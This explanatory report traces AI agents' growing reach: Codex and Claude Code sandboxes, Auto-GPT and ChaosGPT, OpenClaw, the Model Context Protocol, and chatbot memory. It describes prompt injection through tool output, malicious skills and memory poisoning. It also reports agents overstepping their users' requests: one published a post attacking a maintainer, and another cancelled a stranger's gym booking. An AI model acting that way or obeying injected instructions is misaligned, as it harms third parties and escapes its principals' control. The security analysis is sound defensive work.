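Anthropic's help page lists two contradictory defaults for file creation on Team plans, one with network access and one without. At companies that use Codex in the cloud, an administrator must allow internet access before employees can turn it on, according to OpenAI. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI announced "Codex Cloud", which gives each task its own isolated workspace, but OpenAI did not mention internet access in the release note.

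Of the two agents that run on a user's own computer, Codex starts inside a sandbox, while Claude Code's users have to turn theirs on. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages work outside it under separate rules. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a required program is missing, Claude Code runs the commands without it unless the user has chosen otherwise. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, and the user's settings determine whether someone has to approve the retry.

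Users can also switch off the sandbox's file restrictions but keep its network restrictions. Anthropic warns that a command could then rewrite Claude Code's settings file and give itself wider access the next time it runs, an example of the company's earlier point that each restriction depends on the other.

OpenAI restricts Codex's internet access when its own staff use it. The company allows the sites it expects Codex to need, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

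## Agents built by outside developers, from Auto-GPT to OpenClaw

OpenAI's early limits on browsing and code execution applied to ChatGPT but not to the models behind it. The company also sold access to those models through an API, and customers decided what their programs did with the text it returned. In March 2023, one week after OpenAI announced a read-only browser and an offline code interpreter, an independent developer released a program that let GPT-4 search the web and manage files without a user prompting each step.

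### Auto-GPT

Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the video game company Significant Gravitas, wrote the program Auto-GPT. Anyone could download it for free and change its code, but users needed a paid OpenAI account and an API key, a secret code OpenAI uses to identify which customer to charge.

One early user had Auto-GPT research the best headphones. A task like that runs roughly as follows:

1. The user gives the agent a name, a role and an objective, and can add up to five sub-goals.
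2. Auto-GPT sends these to the model with a list of commands that it can carry out. The model breaks the objective into smaller tasks and writes a command for the first one, such as a web search for headphone reviews.
3. Auto-GPT runs the search.
4. It adds the results to the text that it will send to the model next.
5. The model receives the objective again along with the new results, and writes another command, perhaps to open a review or save some notes in a file. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the model declares the task finished or the user stops the program.

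Auto-GPT soon became the top trending project on GitHub, and Richards's company raised $12 million that October. But the program worked badly. It invented facts, compounded its own mistakes and got stuck repeating the same subtask, which developers attributed to its failure to remember what it had already done. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, blamed the limited amount of text the model could take in at once. When Will Knight of *Wired* asked it for a public figure's email address, it did not find the right one.

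Getting stuck was also expensive. GPT-4 cost at least $0.03 per 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) of input and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output. A step that used 4,000 tokens of input and 500 of output cost at least 15 cents, so an agent stuck in a loop for 100 such steps wasted at least $15.

Within four weeks of GPT-4's release, somebody used Auto-GPT to make ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to destroy humanity and attain immortality, among other things. It reportedly researched nuclear weapons and posted disparaging tweets about people. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, the user supplied the goal in a sentence and free software supplied some affordances. ChaosGPT seems to have stayed harmless more because the model was weak at long tasks than because its tools were limited.

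### Function calling becomes an official feature

Programs like Auto-GPT had to ask the model to write its commands in a fixed format, and a missing bracket or a stray sentence could make a command unusable. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced a fix on 13 June. Developers could describe their functions to the model in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. OpenAI had fine-tuned new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to recognise when a request needed one of those functions and to reply with the inputs in the right format.

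For example, if a user asks the model to invite a friend for coffee, it can return the function name "send_email" with the recipient and message filled in, and the developer's code sends the email.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI was responding to what developers already did. It began the announcement by praising the applications they had built on its models in the previous few months. It also described function calling as a way to "more reliably connect" the models to tools, which implies that people had been connecting them less reliably. Willison (2023) wrote the same day that the feature was effectively an implementation of ReAct, an existing technique in which a model alternates between reasoning and actions. But OpenAI did not mention Auto-GPT, and it could also have learned from its own plugins. Function calling made an existing practice official, though it is unclear how much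 outside agents contributed to that.

OpenAI left the safeguards largely to developers. It acknowledged that prompt injection through a tool's output was still a risk, and said it was working on this and other risks. In the meantime, it advised developers to use only trusted tools and to ask users to confirm actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. Developers were free to ignore this advice, whereas OpenAI had set the approval rules for plugins itself because ChatGPT was its own product.

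### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the assistant now called OpenClaw in November 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that he had expected others to build such an assistant and made one himself when they didn't. He says the first version took him an hour, according to the introduction to his interview in trend's *Chancen der KI*. The program went by several names, including Clawdbot, until Anthropic complained that Clawdbot infringed its trademark on Claude. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later.

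OpenClaw runs on the user's computer. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes its central part, the gateway, as a program that connects the computer to messaging services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and iMessage. When the user sends a message, the gateway gathers the chat history, a list of permitted tools and any "skills" (folders of instructions for particular jobs), and sends them to a language model. The model can then run programs, edit files and browse the web on that computer, and use any accounts the user has connected.

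OpenClaw keeps its memory in ordinary text files. According to *Agents Unleashed*, the default files describe the user, the agent, the available tools and the rules for the agent's behaviour. Another file, HEARTBEAT.md, contains instructions on when and how to connect with different applications. Both the user and the agent can edit these files, so the agent can rewrite the rules it is supposed to follow.

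OpenClaw can also start work on a schedule. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, gives the example of an agent that checks its owner's email at six every morning, drafts replies, and can send them before the owner is awake to approve them. OpenClaw therefore lets users loosen all five kinds of restriction, so that it can reach their accounts, change what it finds there, use a command line, keep notes indefinitely and act without asking.

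None of these pieces was new. O'Reilly attributes OpenClaw's success partly to its presence in apps people already used, but mainly to better models. These could chain tools and recover from errors where Auto-GPT had got lost. If that is right, affordances similar to those of 2023 had much larger effects because the models had improved. This fits the earlier suggestion that the threshold A₀ falls as intelligence rises, although OpenClaw also had access to more of its users' accounts than Auto-GPT typically did.

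### How many people used it

The project gained 25,000 GitHub stars in one day, O'Reilly reports. By mid-February it had more than 100,000 stars, and its website had drawn 2 million visitors in a week, according to a Steinberger post cited in iTnews' *OpenClaw founder joins OpenAI*. It had 247,000 stars by 2 March. The company AI.com advertised during the Super Bowl and called its product an easy and secure version of OpenClaw, though Willison (2026) found that visitors could only reserve a username. In March, people in Shenzhen queued to have OpenClaw installed, according to Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*.

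A star is only a bookmark, so these figures measure interest better than use. Better evidence of use comes from security researchers who looked for copies of OpenClaw that strangers could reach over the internet. O'Reilly reports a total of 135,000, and Xataka reports a peak of 42,000. The two counts may come from different dates or methods, but even the lower one means that tens of thousands of people were running the program. Many more probably ran copies that the researchers could not see.

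### Security problems and unrequested actions

OpenClaw's default configuration accepted connections from any network without a password, according to O'Reilly, and more than 15,000 of the exposed copies had a flaw that let an attacker run code on the machine.

Other attackers spread malicious skills through the public marketplace where people share them. Koi Security audited 2,857 skills and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious, Xataka reports. O'Reilly mentions more than 800 malicious skills, some of which stole passwords. VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, later agreed to scan the marketplace's skills.

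TechRadar's *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, written by an employee of a security company, argues that the underlying problem is concentrated access. Organisations used to secure email, documents and finance systems separately, and OpenClaw gives one assistant access to all of them. Security companies profit from such warnings, but Rehberger stole his own email through ChatGPT plugins in 2023, which showed how an attacker can combine two harmless-looking tools. The risk may be greater with OpenClaw because a user may connect a dozen tools.

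*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined what users and developers reported. The researchers analysed in detail 162 of more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 180 of 358 GitHub issues tagged as security problems. Many of the weaknesses were conventional software flaws, made worse by their interaction with the agent's memory, tools and stored passwords. The researchers also collected 543 suggested fixes and concluded that no single type would be enough. Their data can't show how often OpenClaw users come to harm, since people mostly post when something has gone wrong or worries them.

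Some agents caused trouble without any attacker:

- In February 2026 an agent that appeared to be running on OpenClaw submitted a change to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, rejected the change. Willison describes how the agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.
- The same month, a student named Jack Luo found that his agent had made him a profile on a dating site for AI agents and was screening possible matches. He had only told it to explore its abilities and join platforms for agents.
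- In August an Australian asked his agent to book a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system let anyone cancel anyone else's reservation, tried this on the person at the top of the waiting list, and reported that its user had moved from fourth place to third, in a message that Willison quoted.

These cases are anecdotes and the damage was small. But OpenAI promised in 2023 that plugins would act at a user's explicit request, and as far as anyone has reported, none of these users explicitly requested what the agent did. The gym's website had no check to stop the cancellation, so the only safeguard was the agent's own restraint, which failed.

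### Bans, imitations and a job at OpenAI

China's industry ministry warned in February 2026 that a badly configured OpenClaw could expose its users to cyberattacks. In March the government moved to restrict its use at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. Meanwhile, several local governments announced support for an OpenClaw industry. Slashdot's *OpenClaw 2.0 Is Here, Ushering In the Era of 'Multiplayer' AI Coding* (2026) links to a February headline about Meta and other AI companies restricting the program over security fears.

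These restrictions applied only to particular workplaces, and everyone else could still install OpenClaw. Some of the companies that were wary of OpenClaw were also interested in the idea. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, and by May Microsoft was testing a product based on it internally. Meta bought Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had developed around OpenClaw, and launched its own personal agent in September, Xataka reports. Google, Nvidia and Perplexity also released competitors, while Xiaomi and LG built theirs on OpenClaw's code.

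On 15 February 2026 Sam Altman announced that Steinberger would join OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation, which OpenAI would continue to support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). According to Fortune, Steinberger had been losing up to $10,000 a month on server costs and had also heard from Mark Zuckerberg. Steinberger wrote in *OpenClaw, OpenAI and the future* that he wanted to make an agent even his mother could use, rather than build another large company. He thought this would require access to the newest models and much more work on safety.

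By November he was using Dots, OpenAI's personal agent, and had about 50 agents working for him at once. He told trend that he gives his private agents a lot of freedom, but that at work each agent has to give a second "guardian" agent a justification for actions such as sending files.

OpenClaw kept growing without him in charge. The foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026, and TechSpot reported that its roughly 16,000 merged changes were about half of all those in the project's history. The team had aimed to simplify installation. *The Register*, a technology news site, complained that the release made a dangerous tool easier to install without making it secure by default, since the sandbox still did not switch on automatically and OpenClaw stored passwords unencrypted. In September the software company Red Hat began sponsoring the foundation to help make agents safe enough for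 businesses (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*). In October OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* added full backups and support for apps that use the Model Context Protocol.

### What a model's developer can still control

OpenClaw needs a language model to work, and many of its users pay a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI for access to one. That gives the company some control over an agent it did not build.

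A model's developer can forbid certain uses in its terms of service, train the model to refuse certain requests, and close a customer's account. It can also monitor traffic, and agents produce a lot of it because the scaffold sends the model tool descriptions, retrieved pages and the results of earlier actions. It can withdraw a model from everyone, as OpenAI did when it removed GPT-4, Auto-GPT's original model, from its API on 23 October 2026.

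Anthropic used its terms to bar users from running OpenClaw on their Claude subscriptions, according to Xataka. But users could also pay for a model through an API, so the ban may have affected the price of running OpenClaw on Claude more than their ability to do so.

Monitoring is also limited, because the company can read the function calls its model writes but can't see what the customer's software does with them. A function named "save_note" might save a note or publish it on the internet. Closing an account doesn't necessarily stop the agent either, since OpenClaw supports models from several companies and its owner can switch to another.

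### Open-weight models

A developer has none of these powers once people can run its model themselves. A language model consists largely of its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main commercial models on servers they control and sell only the output. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. *Agents Unleashed* lists one such model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, as a default choice for OpenClaw alongside Claude Opus. Chinese developers have also adapted OpenClaw for models from DeepSeek, which also publishes its weights.

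When OpenClaw runs on a downloaded copy of Llama, Meta receives no requests to monitor and has no account to close. Meta's licence can prohibit harmful uses, but the company is unlikely to discover a breach on a private computer. Meta may have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with a copy can train it further until it complies. Meta can publish a safer version or take down the files, but neither step affects copies people already have.

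Withholding training in tool use would do little to prevent outside developers from building agents. Auto-GPT worked to some extent with models that OpenAI had not yet trained for function calling, because a scaffold only needs a model that can write commands in an agreed format. Once a model's developer releases its weights, the developer can therefore no longer enforce affordance restrictions.

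Cost still limits who can run these models. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each, or about 35 when compressed to half a byte each. The text the model is working on needs additional memory. The Mac mini, a small desktop computer, became so popular for hosting OpenClaw that the versions with more memory sold out. Xataka says rising hardware prices have made local models difficult for ordinary users. A person who can't afford the hardware can rent it from a cloud company. That company could refuse a customer it distrusted, but it did not develop the model and has no particular reason to know which tools the model is using.

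## The Model Context Protocol and the growth of action tools

By 2024 anyone who could program could build an agent, but connecting it to other software was tedious. Each service needed a connector, the code that turns a model's tool calls into requests the service accepts, and a connector written for one AI application generally did not work in another. Ten applications and a hundred services could therefore need up to 10 × 100 = 1,000 connectors. If everyone follows a shared standard, each application and each service implements it once, for a total of 10 + 100 = 110 implementations. An eleventh application then takes one more implementation instead of a hundred more connectors. (With only one application, the standard saves nothing.)

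OpenAI predicted in its 2023 plugins announcement that open standards for connecting language models to other software would emerge, but the one that caught on came from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?*, David Soria Parra was frustrated by constantly copying code between the Claude Desktop app and his code editor. He and Justin Spahr-Summers designed the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to solve the problem. They based it on the Language Server Protocol, which lets different code editors share the same support software for a programming language.

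### From discovering a tool to using it

MCP involves three pieces of software. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools to the host, usually for a single service or environment, and it can run on the user's own computer. The host creates a client for each server to handle the connection.

Documentation from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project illustrates the exchange with a weather server:

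1. The client can begin by asking the server which versions of the protocol it supports and what it offers.
2. The client requests a list of tools. The server returns an entry for each one, with a name (here "weather_current"), a description and the inputs it takes. This tool requires a location and optionally takes a choice of units.
3. The host combines the tools from all its servers into one list for the model.
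4. When the user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model writes a call to "weather_current" with "San Francisco" and "imperial" as the inputs.
5. The host routes the call to the weather server and passes the result back to the model, as with any other tool.

The host's developer doesn't have to know about the weather tool in advance, because the server supplies the description. A server can also notify a host when its list of tools changes, if the host has asked for such updates. A model can therefore gain a new tool during a conversation, without anyone altering the model or the host.

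The host has to rely on the server's description, because this exchange would not show whether "weather_current" also recorded every location users asked about. The same format works for a tool that sends money.

### Release and adoption

Anthropic released MCP as open-source software on 25 November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it mainly as a way to give models access to data, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic open-sources protocol for connecting AI models to datasets and tools* (2024) reported the same day that models could also modify data in outside applications. The servers Anthropic supplied at launch included one for Puppeteer, software that controls a web browser, so MCP had a general-purpose tool from the start.

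The protocol's designers left human approval to the makers of host applications. The first tools specification (Model Context Protocol, 2024) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. But it does not require any particular way of involving the user, so an application that runs every call without asking can still conform to the standard. Servers, however, must check inputs, control access and limit how often a model calls their tools. A Model Context Protocol draft from 2026 keeps human approval as a recommendation.

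OpenAI adopted MCP four months after its rival Anthropic released it. "People love MCP", Sam Altman wrote on 26 March 2025, in a post quoted in Dubach's *MCP vs A2A in 2026*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) reported that OpenAI first supported it in its toolkit for building agents. OpenAI added support for remote servers to its API at the end of May, and soon afterwards let people build custom connectors to their own systems, according to Hugging Face's *MCP is at a Tipping Point*. Google also announced support in its Gemini API at the end of May.

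ChatGPT had been able to write to outside services since the first plugins, so MCP did not introduce that ability.

On 9 December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the fund, with support from Google, Microsoft and others. According to the Model Context Protocol project (2025), the fund's board would decide on budgets, members and new projects, while MCP's existing maintainers would keep control of its technical direction.

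At the time of the transfer, the project reported 10,000 active servers and more than 97 million monthly downloads of its software development kits. By July 2026, monthly downloads had passed 400 million, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Download counts don't measure the number of users, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. As a more direct measure, the software-monitoring company Honeycomb said in a testimonial for the July release that agents now made nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month.

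Anthropic has since begun a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for agents that operate physical devices. Its first users are scientific laboratories and advanced manufacturers.

### Who decides what a model can reach

When ChatGPT plugins launched, OpenAI chose which developers could build them. Developers can publish an MCP server without permission from the company that trained the model, and users only need a host that accepts the server. MCP's maintainers decide how hosts and servers exchange messages, but tools don't need their approval to work.

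On 5 December 2024, ten days after MCP's release, somebody published an unofficial server that let Claude and other AI assistants create and manage events in Google Calendar. Anthropic added its own Google Calendar tool to Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) uses this example to show that public tools can be an early sign of what AI companies will later offer everyone. Even if Anthropic or OpenAI had withheld calendar access as a precaution, people willing to install a server could still have used it.

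A model's developer keeps more control when it also makes the host, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. When another company's code editor uses an OpenAI model, that company decides which servers the editor accepts and when actions need approval. The server's author decides what each tool does, and the user decides which servers to install.

Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* reports that Zapier alone lists 30,000 tools across 7,000 services, and that Shopify has enabled MCP for millions of online shops.

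### What Stein found in 177,436 public tools

Merlin Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, studied what kinds of tools agents were using. He collected MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026 from GitHub and Smithery, a registry of servers. He then removed duplicates, servers with no stars, and pages that were not servers or did not clearly list their tools, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

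Stein divided the tools into perception tools, which read or retrieve data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which do things such as edit a file, send an email or steer a drone. He used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify them, and 14 people with graduate degrees in machine learning agreed with its choices 81% of the time.

Stein also separated narrow-purpose tools from general-purpose ones. The human reviewers agreed with Claude less often on this distinction, 72% of the time. The table gives his examples and each category's overall share.

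| Category | Narrow-purpose example | General-purpose example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | Search Ticketmaster for tickets | Search the internet | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Reason through biomedical questions | Check any website for accessibility problems | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase | Control a computer with mouse clicks | 36.0% | 64.8% |

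Half of the published tools only read data, but action tools' share of monthly downloads, which Stein used as a proxy for use, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Tools for particular programs accounted for most of the rise at first, but tools that control a browser or a whole computer later accounted for a growing part of it.

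General-purpose tools of all kinds grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads were of servers that could take actions. The general-purpose share of published servers stayed at about 21%, so the growth reflects what people downloaded more than what developers published.

Agents can do better with narrow tools, where they exist, than with a mouse and keyboard alone. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 158 MCP tools in addition to a mouse and keyboard. Installing an extension in a code editor took at least four steps on screen but only one tool call. With the tools, the success rate of OpenAI's o3 rose from 8.3% to 20.4% with a 15-step limit, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 40.1% to 43.3% with a 50-step limit. These are 2025 models, and the comparison may overstate the tools' benefit because o3 wrote some of them from its own successful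 solutions to the benchmark's tasks, though human reviewers removed tools that were useful for only one task. A browser has the advantage of working on almost any website without anyone writing a connector first.

### How far downloads can show use

A download shows that a person or automated process installed a server, but not whether a model called the server's tools. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, taken from public registries of Python and JavaScript packages. The figures leave out remote servers, which need no installation, and the ready-made connectors in chatbots such as Claude. He warns that they may mostly reflect developers trying out tools rather than routine use.

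The method also gives more weight to servers with many tools, because Stein assumes that each installation of a server means one use of every tool on it. Suppose that people install two servers 100 times each. One has a single search tool, and the other has 20 browser tools, 15 of which are action tools. The method would record 2,100 uses and count 1,500 of them (71%) as actions, even though half of the installations were of the server that only searches.

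The 13 most popular servers in the JavaScript library account for 79% of its downloads, so the total could shift noticeably if Claude misclassified one of them. The 27% starting point comes from the month of MCP's release, when there were very few downloads. The rise among companies' own tools does not independently confirm the overall rise, because company servers account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads in the data.

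The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but it would be hard to explain away the whole shift. The number of public tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, while server downloads grew from 80,000 to 14 million. Even if the action share had stayed at 27%, people would have been installing far more action tools than before. Stein's data leave out tools that companies build for their own private use, so he treats his results as a lower bound on what agents can do.

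Most of this activity is in software development, which accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. To judge the stakes, Stein used a US government survey of how much workers' decisions matter, and found that most action tools support medium-stakes occupations. Finance was an exception, and the number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. In medicine, he found tools that could process images but none that could authorise prescriptions.

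### Tools written with AI

AI systems increasingly help write the tools that other AI systems use. Stein looked for traces of coding agents in each server's first month, such as configuration files or a note crediting Claude Code as a co-author. The share of new servers with such traces rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, and Claude was the main agent in 69% of the AI-assisted servers.

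Some of this rise may come from AI help becoming easier to detect. A developer who copied code from a chatbot in January 2025 left no trace, while coding agents often credit themselves automatically. Stein's method also misses a lot of AI help. In a sample of 197 servers, a commercial AI-text detector flagged the documentation of 85, but his method had found signs of AI in only 24 of those.

AI assistance makes tools much easier to produce, but a person usually decides what to build, so it doesn't mean that an agent chose to give itself a new ability. Stein points out that if agents start making tools for themselves as they need them, the number of public tools will no longer be a good measure of what agents can do.

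### Security problems and new authorisation rules

MCP inherited the vulnerability to prompt injection that Johann Rehberger had exploited in ChatGPT plugins, and Willison warned about it as developers began experimenting with the protocol. Both the text that a server returns and its tool descriptions may contain hidden instructions. An attacker can also combine servers, and a user with a dozen of them has 66 possible pairs. A developer can't test a server with every other server that a user might install.

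Stein argues that an agent is more likely to encounter malicious instructions when it reads the open web, and can act on them only if it has action tools. This is a good reason to watch action tools, but the argument understates the risk of perception tools, as Rehberger's demonstration showed.

MCP also needed rules for account access. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP's designers originally had in mind one application talking to a server on the same machine. Remote servers can hold many people's data, so they need to check who is connecting. Constellation Research's *OpenAI's support puts MCP in pole position as agentic AI standard* reported that the maintainers added a framework based on OAuth 2.1 in early 2025. OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password.

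The Model Context Protocol (2026) release of 28 July tightened these rules. A client must now check which login service issued a login code before using it, which closes a loophole that arose when clients mixed up two services. A client also can't reuse credentials from one login service with another. Requests now carry the tool's name in a header, so a company can allow or block particular tools at the edge of its network without inspecting the whole message. But the effect of these rules depends on how well developers follow them, and Dubach still lists weak credentials, software flaws and inconsistent implementations as practical risks.

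An application authorised to use an account can still take actions the user didn't want. For example, an agent following instructions from a prompt injection still has valid credentials. The July release helps a little by making it easier for a server to pause mid-call and ask the user to confirm. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this feature before its tools run a query that would delete data. However, the server's author has to add the check, so it can't protect users from a malicious server.

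## Persistent memory

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Training sets its weights, and using the model doesn't change them. Within a chat, the scaffold resends the earlier messages with each new message, but a new chat starts without them.

To add memory, the scaffold stores text somewhere and puts some of it into the context of later chats. Products do this in four main ways, and often combine them:

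- **Saved notes.** The model calls a tool that stores a short fact about the user, and the scaffold adds the stored facts to each new chat.
- **Search.** The scaffold looks through old conversations for relevant passages and adds those.
- **Summaries.** A background process reads many chats and writes a profile of the user.
- **Files.** An agent writes and edits its own files and reads them in later sessions, as OpenClaw does.

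### What enters the context

ChatGPT's first memory feature used saved notes. Willison, in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, found that OpenAI had simply given the model a new tool called "bio", with a description saying that whatever the model wrote to it would appear in future conversations. Suppose that a user mentions being vegetarian:

1. On Monday the context contains OpenAI's general instructions, the description of the bio tool, and the user's message, "I'm vegetarian. What can I do with a cauliflower?"
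2. The model suggests a recipe and also writes a call to the bio tool with the note "User is vegetarian".
3. The scaffold saves the note to the user's account.
4. On Friday the user opens a new chat and asks for three dinner ideas. The context now contains the general instructions, the tool description, the saved note and the new question, but nothing about cauliflower.
5. The model suggests three vegetarian dinners.

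With search, the model would save no note on Monday, and on Friday the scaffold might retrieve Monday's conversation about cauliflower. With a summary, a separate process would later read Monday's chat and might add a line about the user's diet to a longer profile. In the saved-note version, the model on Friday cannot tell from the note whether the user ever said what it records.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT on 13 February 2024 with a small portion of free and Plus users. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), memory was meant to save people from repeating themselves and make later conversations more helpful. Users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself. OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked it to. By September 2024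 the feature was available on free and paid plans.

On 10 April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as the saved notes. Plus and Pro subscribers got this first, and free users got a lighter version in June. The feature was off by default for people who had already turned memory off, and apparently on by default for everyone else.

OpenAI's *Dreaming* says the change was meant to fix weaknesses in saved notes. The model usually needed a strong cue, such as the word "remember", to write one, and notes went out of date. A note about a trip to Singapore in July would still be there in August. "Dreaming" is OpenAI's name for a background process that reads past chats and keeps revising what ChatGPT remembers. In June 2026 OpenAI launched a more capable version and said it could now offer dreaming to free users too, because it had cut the computing power needed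 to serve them to about a fifth. Free users had waited because of cost and quality rather than safety.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory can now also use stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region.

### Claude

Claude became able to search past chats in August 2025, as BGR's *Claude Memory Is Now Available To Pro And Max Subscribers* reported. Users could ask what they had discussed about a topic, and Claude would look it up. Automatic memory followed on 11 September, initially for workplace customers. Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams* described it as "fully optional" and meant to remove the need to explain the same context again.

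Anthropic launched memory with three limits. It started with workplace users and promised more testing before expanding availability. It designed memory to avoid sensitive topics. It also gave each project (a folder of related chats) a separate memory, which it described as a "safety guardrail" that kept sensitive conversations contained.

Anthropic has since loosened all three. In October 2025 it began extending memory to individual subscribers on its Max and Pro plans, after testing whether memory could reinforce harmful patterns, make Claude too accommodating, or help people bypass its safeguards. Anthropic said it had adjusted the feature as a result but published no figures. Free users got memory in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. That August, Anthropic let users include sensitive topics such as health and religion in memory, though this setting is off by default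 and some information, such as government ID numbers, remains excluded. Claude can now also refer to a project's memory in chats outside the project, unless the user changes a setting to keep the two separate, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

In October 2025 individual subscribers had to turn memory on in their settings, but by August 2026 it was on by default for all individual plans. It is also on by default for each member of most organisations created since 31 October 2026.

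In August, Anthropic announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that chat would share one memory with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, when Cowork runs in the cloud. Something Claude noted in a casual chat can therefore affect how the agent carries out a task weeks later, and the agent's notes can affect later chats.

### Gemini

Until August 2025, Google's Gemini could recall past chats only for subscribers who asked it to, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Temporary Chat’ and ‘personal context’* (2025). That month, Google began letting Gemini learn from past chats automatically, with the setting on by default. 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that the feature was reaching free users everywhere except Europe. It began reaching UK users on 29 April 2026, also on by default, according to PPC Land.

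Google was more cautious with data from its other services. In January 2026, it announced in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Gemini could draw on apps such as Gmail and Google Photos, but only if the user chose to connect them. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* pointed out that declining this offer doesn't turn off memory of past chats.

| Product | As of | Default | Main controls | Stated purpose |
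| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | October 2026 | Apparently on for personal accounts | Correct or delete memories; turn memory off; use a temporary chat | Less repetition and more helpful answers |
| Claude | November 2026 | On for individual plans; off in most older organisations until each member turns it on | Read, edit or delete each entry; pause or reset memory; turn it off for one chat | No need to explain context again |
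| Gemini | April 2026 | On for past chats; off for connected apps | Turn either off; delete past chats; use a temporary chat | A "personal, proactive and powerful" assistant |

### Which condition memory belongs to

Memory doesn't quite fit the idea of an affordance. Saving a note is an action, because it changes something outside the model, and it lets the system influence future conversations. But remembering a user's diet doesn't let a chatbot contact websites or edit files that it couldn't before.

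Bengio and colleagues include memory in their definition of intelligence and connect persistence to goal-directedness. In their plan for the Scientist AI, they list "no persistent internal or external recurrence" among the ways to prevent agentic behaviour from emerging. Recurrence means that a system's earlier states or outputs feed back into it later. Without it, the system starts afresh with each question. Elsewhere they suggest that an AI will be less able to form dangerous plans if it can only plan over a short horizon.

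The connection makes sense because a long plan has to carry over from one session to the next. Memory gives an agent a place to write the plan down. Without it, a bad plan disappears when the session ends, unless the agent has left a copy somewhere it will read again. A stored note can also act as a goal itself, like a goal that the scaffold writes into the model's input, except that the note returns in every later session.

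Memory is therefore hard to treat purely as a feature that a developer provides or withholds. Any agent that can save a file and open it a week later has a memory, whether or not the developer calls it one. This persistence results from the agent's affordances and may in turn make the agent more goal-directed.

This doesn't refute the affordance condition, but the threshold A₀ may be lower for a system that can pursue a goal for months than for one that starts again every hour. If so, a developer who added memory but no new tools could bring the system closer to the threshold while concluding that its reach hadn't changed. The memories in consumer chatbots mostly concern people's jobs, preferences and projects, and are far from a months-long plan. Researchers have mainly tested a simpler problem, in which an outsider plants the goal.

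### Planted memories

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets a false or malicious entry into a system's memory, often by prompt injection. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice if it believes the email, while an agent with memory may store the claim as a preference and leak every later invoice too, using the same email tool.

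Some early results probably overstated the danger. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) discusses an earlier attack that reportedly planted its entries in the agent's memory more than 95% of the time and achieved its aim more than 70% of the time on most datasets. The paper notes, however, that the tests largely used idealised or controlled settings.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested a more realistic attacker, who controls a document that the user shares with an assistant but can't see or edit the assistant's memory. The attack has to succeed at three stages:

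P(success) = P(write) × P(retrieve | written) × P(act | written and retrieved)

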